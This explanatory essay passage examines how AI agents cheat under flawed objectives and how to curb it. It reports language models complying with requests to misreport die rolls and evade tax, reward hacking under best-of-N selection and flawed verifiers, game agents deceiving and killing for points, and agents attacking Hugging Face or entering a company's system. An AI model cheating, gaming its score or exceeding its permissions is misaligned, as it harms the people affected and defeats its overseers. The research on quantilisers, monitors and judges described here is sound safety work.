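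Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report them, and instructed it in one of three ways.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| By themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

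The researchers' explanation is that setting a goal lets people ask for cheating without saying how to do it. People find it harder to think well of themselves when they write "if the roll is 2, report 6" than when they set a goal by turning a dial.

The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. The figure for the dial should be read with that in mind, though the main results also held when the researchers used the reported rolls instead of these categories. The program only changed the numbers until their total matched the dial, so the experiment doesn't show a machine finding an unethical strategy. It shows that the person who sets the objective may be glad to leave the means out of it, which is a problem for any safeguard that the owner has to add herself.

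### General reminders and specific bans

In a later part of the study, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, which the researchers gave to human agents and four language models. When the instructions asked for full cheating on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Human agents were much more likely to refuse, even though they earned more by complying.

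Köbis and colleagues then added one of three messages. The general one was a reminder that "dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity". The specific one described misreporting a die roll as dishonest. The third was a ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." Each message appeared either in the system instructions, which developers usually write, or at the end of the user's request.

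GPT-4, the oldest of the four, became mostly honest whichever message was used, in either position. The other three kept cheating most of the time unless the ban came at the end of the request. In a second task, agents could under-report income to avoid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out 26% of requests to declare no income, compared with about 61% for the models. The ban at the end of the request again worked best, while the specific reminder in the system instructions made no detectable difference.

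These four models are old, and they were obeying a request to cheat rather than looking for the most effective way to succeed. But explicit rules still matter for newer agents. In Anthropic's reruns of a real incident, a plain note in the instructions stopped Claude Opus 4.7 from entering a company's system.

The effective message named the exact act, but the owner can ban false quotes only if she has thought of them. The general reminder applies to every dishonest plan the agent might invent, including those she hasn't thought of, but it had much less effect. Bans therefore work well against familiar frauds but poorly against means that a capable agent works out for itself.

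### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

Another approach leaves the flawed score alone and limits how hard the agent pursues it. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. For the shop, it would work like this:

1. Start with a range of ordinary plans, each weighted by how likely a human shopkeeper would be to choose it.
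2. Rank them by the balance they should produce.
3. Keep the top fraction q, such as the best 10%.
4. Pick one of those at random, according to the original weights.

This puts a limit on how often the agent can choose an unethical plan. Let D(m) be the probability of drawing plan m from the ordinary range. The plans that remain after the third step have a total probability of q, so the agent divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. No plan can end up more than 1/q times as likely as before, a result that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma. If unethical plans have a total probability of η in the ordinary range, adding up their new probabilities gives

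P(unethical choice) ≤ η / q

With η at 0.01 and q at 0.1, the limit is 0.01/0.1, or 10%. The agent reaches it only if every unethical plan is in the top tenth. A similar limit applies to expected harm. As MIRI explains, the expected damage from an agent that picks from the top 10% is at most ten times that from one that picks from the whole ordinary range.

This limit doesn't depend on the number of plans or on how their returns vary, unlike the chance that a maximiser chooses an unethical plan. The table applies it to the earlier model of a wider search, in which 1% of plans were unethical. Returns are in dollars above the average ethical plan.

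| How the agent chooses | Limit on unethical choices | Actual chance in this model | Average apparent return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random from the top 10% | 10% | 3% | $1,770 |
| At random from the top 1% | 100% | 6% | $2,690 |
| At random from the top 0.1% | None | 14% | $3,430 |
| The best of a million plans | None | 73% | Over $5,100 |

Safety reduces profit here, since the agent that picks from the top 10% of plans earns about a third as much over the average plan as the one that picks the best of a million. With smaller values of q, the actual risk stays moderate in this model, but the guarantee no longer holds. If dishonest plans made up the entire top 1%, an agent that picked from it would always choose a dishonest one.

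The limit also depends on the range of plans the agent starts from. If one ordinary plan in ten involves cheating, as it might in a trade where everyone lies about quotes, the limit gives no guarantee for an agent with q at 0.1. Clean data would help directly in this case, because halving the share of unethical plans in the examples that define "ordinary" also halves the limit.

Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. An agent that makes 20 independent choices, each with a 10% chance of being unethical, has about an 88% chance of making at least one unethical choice. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Choosing one plan for a whole year would avoid this, but the developers would need a realistic range of year-long plans to choose from.

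A critic could add that a quantiliser is little more than a small search. Drawing ten ordinary plans and taking the best gives the same 10% limit, because the agent can choose an unethical plan only if at least one of the ten is unethical. If a task needs a plan that people would think of only once in a million attempts, q has to be about one in a million too, and the limit disappears. So the method is better suited to tasks like running a shop, where a good ordinary plan is enough, than to tasks that nobody has managed before.

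### Quantilisers in practice

Carey shows that the guarantee on overall performance also requires a limit on how far the score can underrate a plan, though it can overrate one by any amount. Without that limit, imitating the demonstrations gives the best guarantee.

He tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately bad scores. In one, a robot that was supposed to move forward was rewarded for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised the reward leaned over and fell. Quantilisers beat the maximising agent in all three tasks. A quantiliser with q at 0.01 also did much better than simple imitation in the robot task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task in which the theory offered a guarantee. The agents had to learn the ordinary range from a limited number of demonstrations, which may explain part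 of the shortfall.

Researchers now apply similar ideas to best-of-N selection. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, as N grew, selection increasingly favoured robot actions that had been scored too highly. Like *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, it considers hedging as a remedy. One form of hedging spreads the choice over several high-scoring candidates, so that a single overrated one can't determine the result.

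*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) calculates the tradeoff this kind of randomness creates for a judge whose errors are normally distributed. Let σᵣ be the spread of the errors and σ the amount of randomness in the choice. With ordinary best-of-N, the average error in the chosen answer's favour keeps growing with N, but with the randomised version it never exceeds σᵣ²/σ. However, the judge then rates the chosen answer above an ordinary one only Φ(σᵣ/(σ√2)) of the time, where Φ is the normal distribution function. If σᵣ and σ are both 1, the error levels off at 1 and the judge rates the chosen answer higher 76% of the time. Halving the randomness raises that rate to 92% but doubles the error.

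### What points cost in 134 text games

None of this requires the agent to notice that a particular act is wrong. In 2023, Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels conduct while an agent plays. It contains 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The agent chooses from a list of actions, and labels record the points each one earns and the harm it does. The benchmark has three measures of conduct:

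- Violations count acts such as deception, theft, spying and killing.
- Disutility counts the scenes in which the agent makes other characters worse off.
- Power adds up the agent's physical energy, money, social influence and influence on people's well-being.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares several agents on ten of the games. Some had learned to earn points through reinforcement learning. The violation and power scores below are scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100.

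| Agent | Share of available points | Violations | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 12% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 30% | 162 | 164 |
| Trained for points, with a penalty for harm | 28% | 106 | 106 |
| Trained for points, then half steered by classifiers | 16% | 100 | 96 |
| Fully steered by classifiers | 12% | 95 | 88 |
| Language model (LLaMA 2 7B) | 13% | 104 | 101 |
| The same model, told to act ethically | 12% | 97 | 99 |

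Training an agent to score points more than doubled its score and raised its ethical violations by 62%. The agent had no demonstrations of lying or stealing to copy. It learned from its score in games whose writers had rewarded wrongdoing, which fits the premise that some unethical means score best. However, its text-reading component had ordinary pretraining, so the experiment doesn't meet the strict definition of clean text. The language-model agents look fairly ethical, but they played only about as well as the random agent. A more capable model could play much better and behave quite differently.

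During training, the penalty lowered the value of any action that a classifier rated as too harmful. The resulting agent kept 93% of the points and avoided about nine-tenths of the extra violations. This is better than one might expect from the theory of fines, perhaps because the classifier examined every action instead of catching one in ten, and because the agent could not hide anything from it.

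Mujtaba and colleagues developed the steering method. It leaves the trained agent alone and mixes its preferences with those of classifiers that predict a particular wrong:

final probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

With α at 0.5, violations fell to the random agent's level, but points fell by almost half. The penalised agent had only slightly more violations and nearly twice as many points, so on these averages the older method looks like the better trade-off. But steering doesn't require retraining, and users can aim it at one kind of violation. An agent fully steered away from deception scored 65 for deception, compared with 98 for the penalised agent.

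Discouraging one kind of wrongdoing can encourage another. Killing and physical harm tended to fall together, but both were negatively correlated with deception and spying. The researchers suggest this is because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a worse one, such as deceiving a guard instead of killing him. When they used the same method to steer the penalised agent towards wrongdoing, its rates of deception and killing came close to those of the agent trained only for points. So an owner who wanted a dishonest agent could undo much of the earlier training without retraining it.

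### Reading the emails as well as the accounts

The penalty and the steering both require evaluating each step as well as the final result. In the shop, this would mean reading each of the agent's emails and comparing it with what the suppliers had offered, because a false quote of $0.70 looks exactly like a real one.

Judging each of an agent's steps also means judging a very large number of harmless ones. The classifiers that Mujtaba and colleagues trained were right about 89% of the time on average and caught about 90% of the wrongs. But some wrongs, such as killing, are rare. The data had nearly 100 examples of killing and close to 20,000 of actions that involved none. At those average rates, a classifier would catch about 90 killings and raise roughly 2,200 false alarms. Penalising the agent for every flagged action would teach it to avoid many innocent ones.

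More capable judges also have problems. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a model called Jev on single choices in MACHIAVELLI. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.92 at ranking choices by harm, and about 0.07 less on held-out games. The benchmark's labels and a bias towards options in certain positions limited the achievable score. In one pair of options, the power-seeking label seems to have marked taking an afternoon nap as worse than pretending to be a rich guest. Jev gave a 97% probability that the pretence was worse. Most people would probably also judge the pretence worse, but an agent trained on the labels would learn to avoid the nap instead.

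### A better judge is still a proxy

Even if developers combine a check on results, a judge of every step and a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, the combined score will sometimes be wrong, and training will still push the agent to raise it. Training no longer rewards inventing a quote, but it does reward writing a misleading email that the judge approves. The developers can add each new trick to the judge's training, but people have to settle the unclear cases, such as quoting a real price that expired last month. Every attempt the agent makes is scored, and people can label only a small fraction of them.

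This argument is convincing about the limit of very strong optimisation, but it is less useful as a guide to what developers should do now, because many serious failures were clear-cut. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had recognised that the attack was unethical, so a judge with similar knowledge could presumably have recognised it too. A judge also doesn't have to be perfect if it makes cheating harder than honest work. For that, the agent must be able to do the task honestly, or at least to report that it can't. The two Gemini models took forbidden shortcuts much less often when they had that option.

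One way to improve a fallible judge is to make it cautious about unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty from the score when an answer is uncertain. In the shop, the penalty would lower the score of a fraud unlike anything the judge had seen, but also of an honest idea that no shopkeeper had tried.

The harm a flawed judge does also depends on how often the agent cheats before training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* simulated training on simple artificial tasks with a checker that accepted some wrong answers. When these hacks made up 10% of answers at the start, training on the checker's verdicts increased correctness. At 30%, correctness rose for a while and then fell. At 50%, it fell throughout the recorded training, even as the reward rose. The same judge can therefore improve an agent that rarely cheats but worsen one that cheats often, so developers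 have a reason to clean the data even if they also judge every step.
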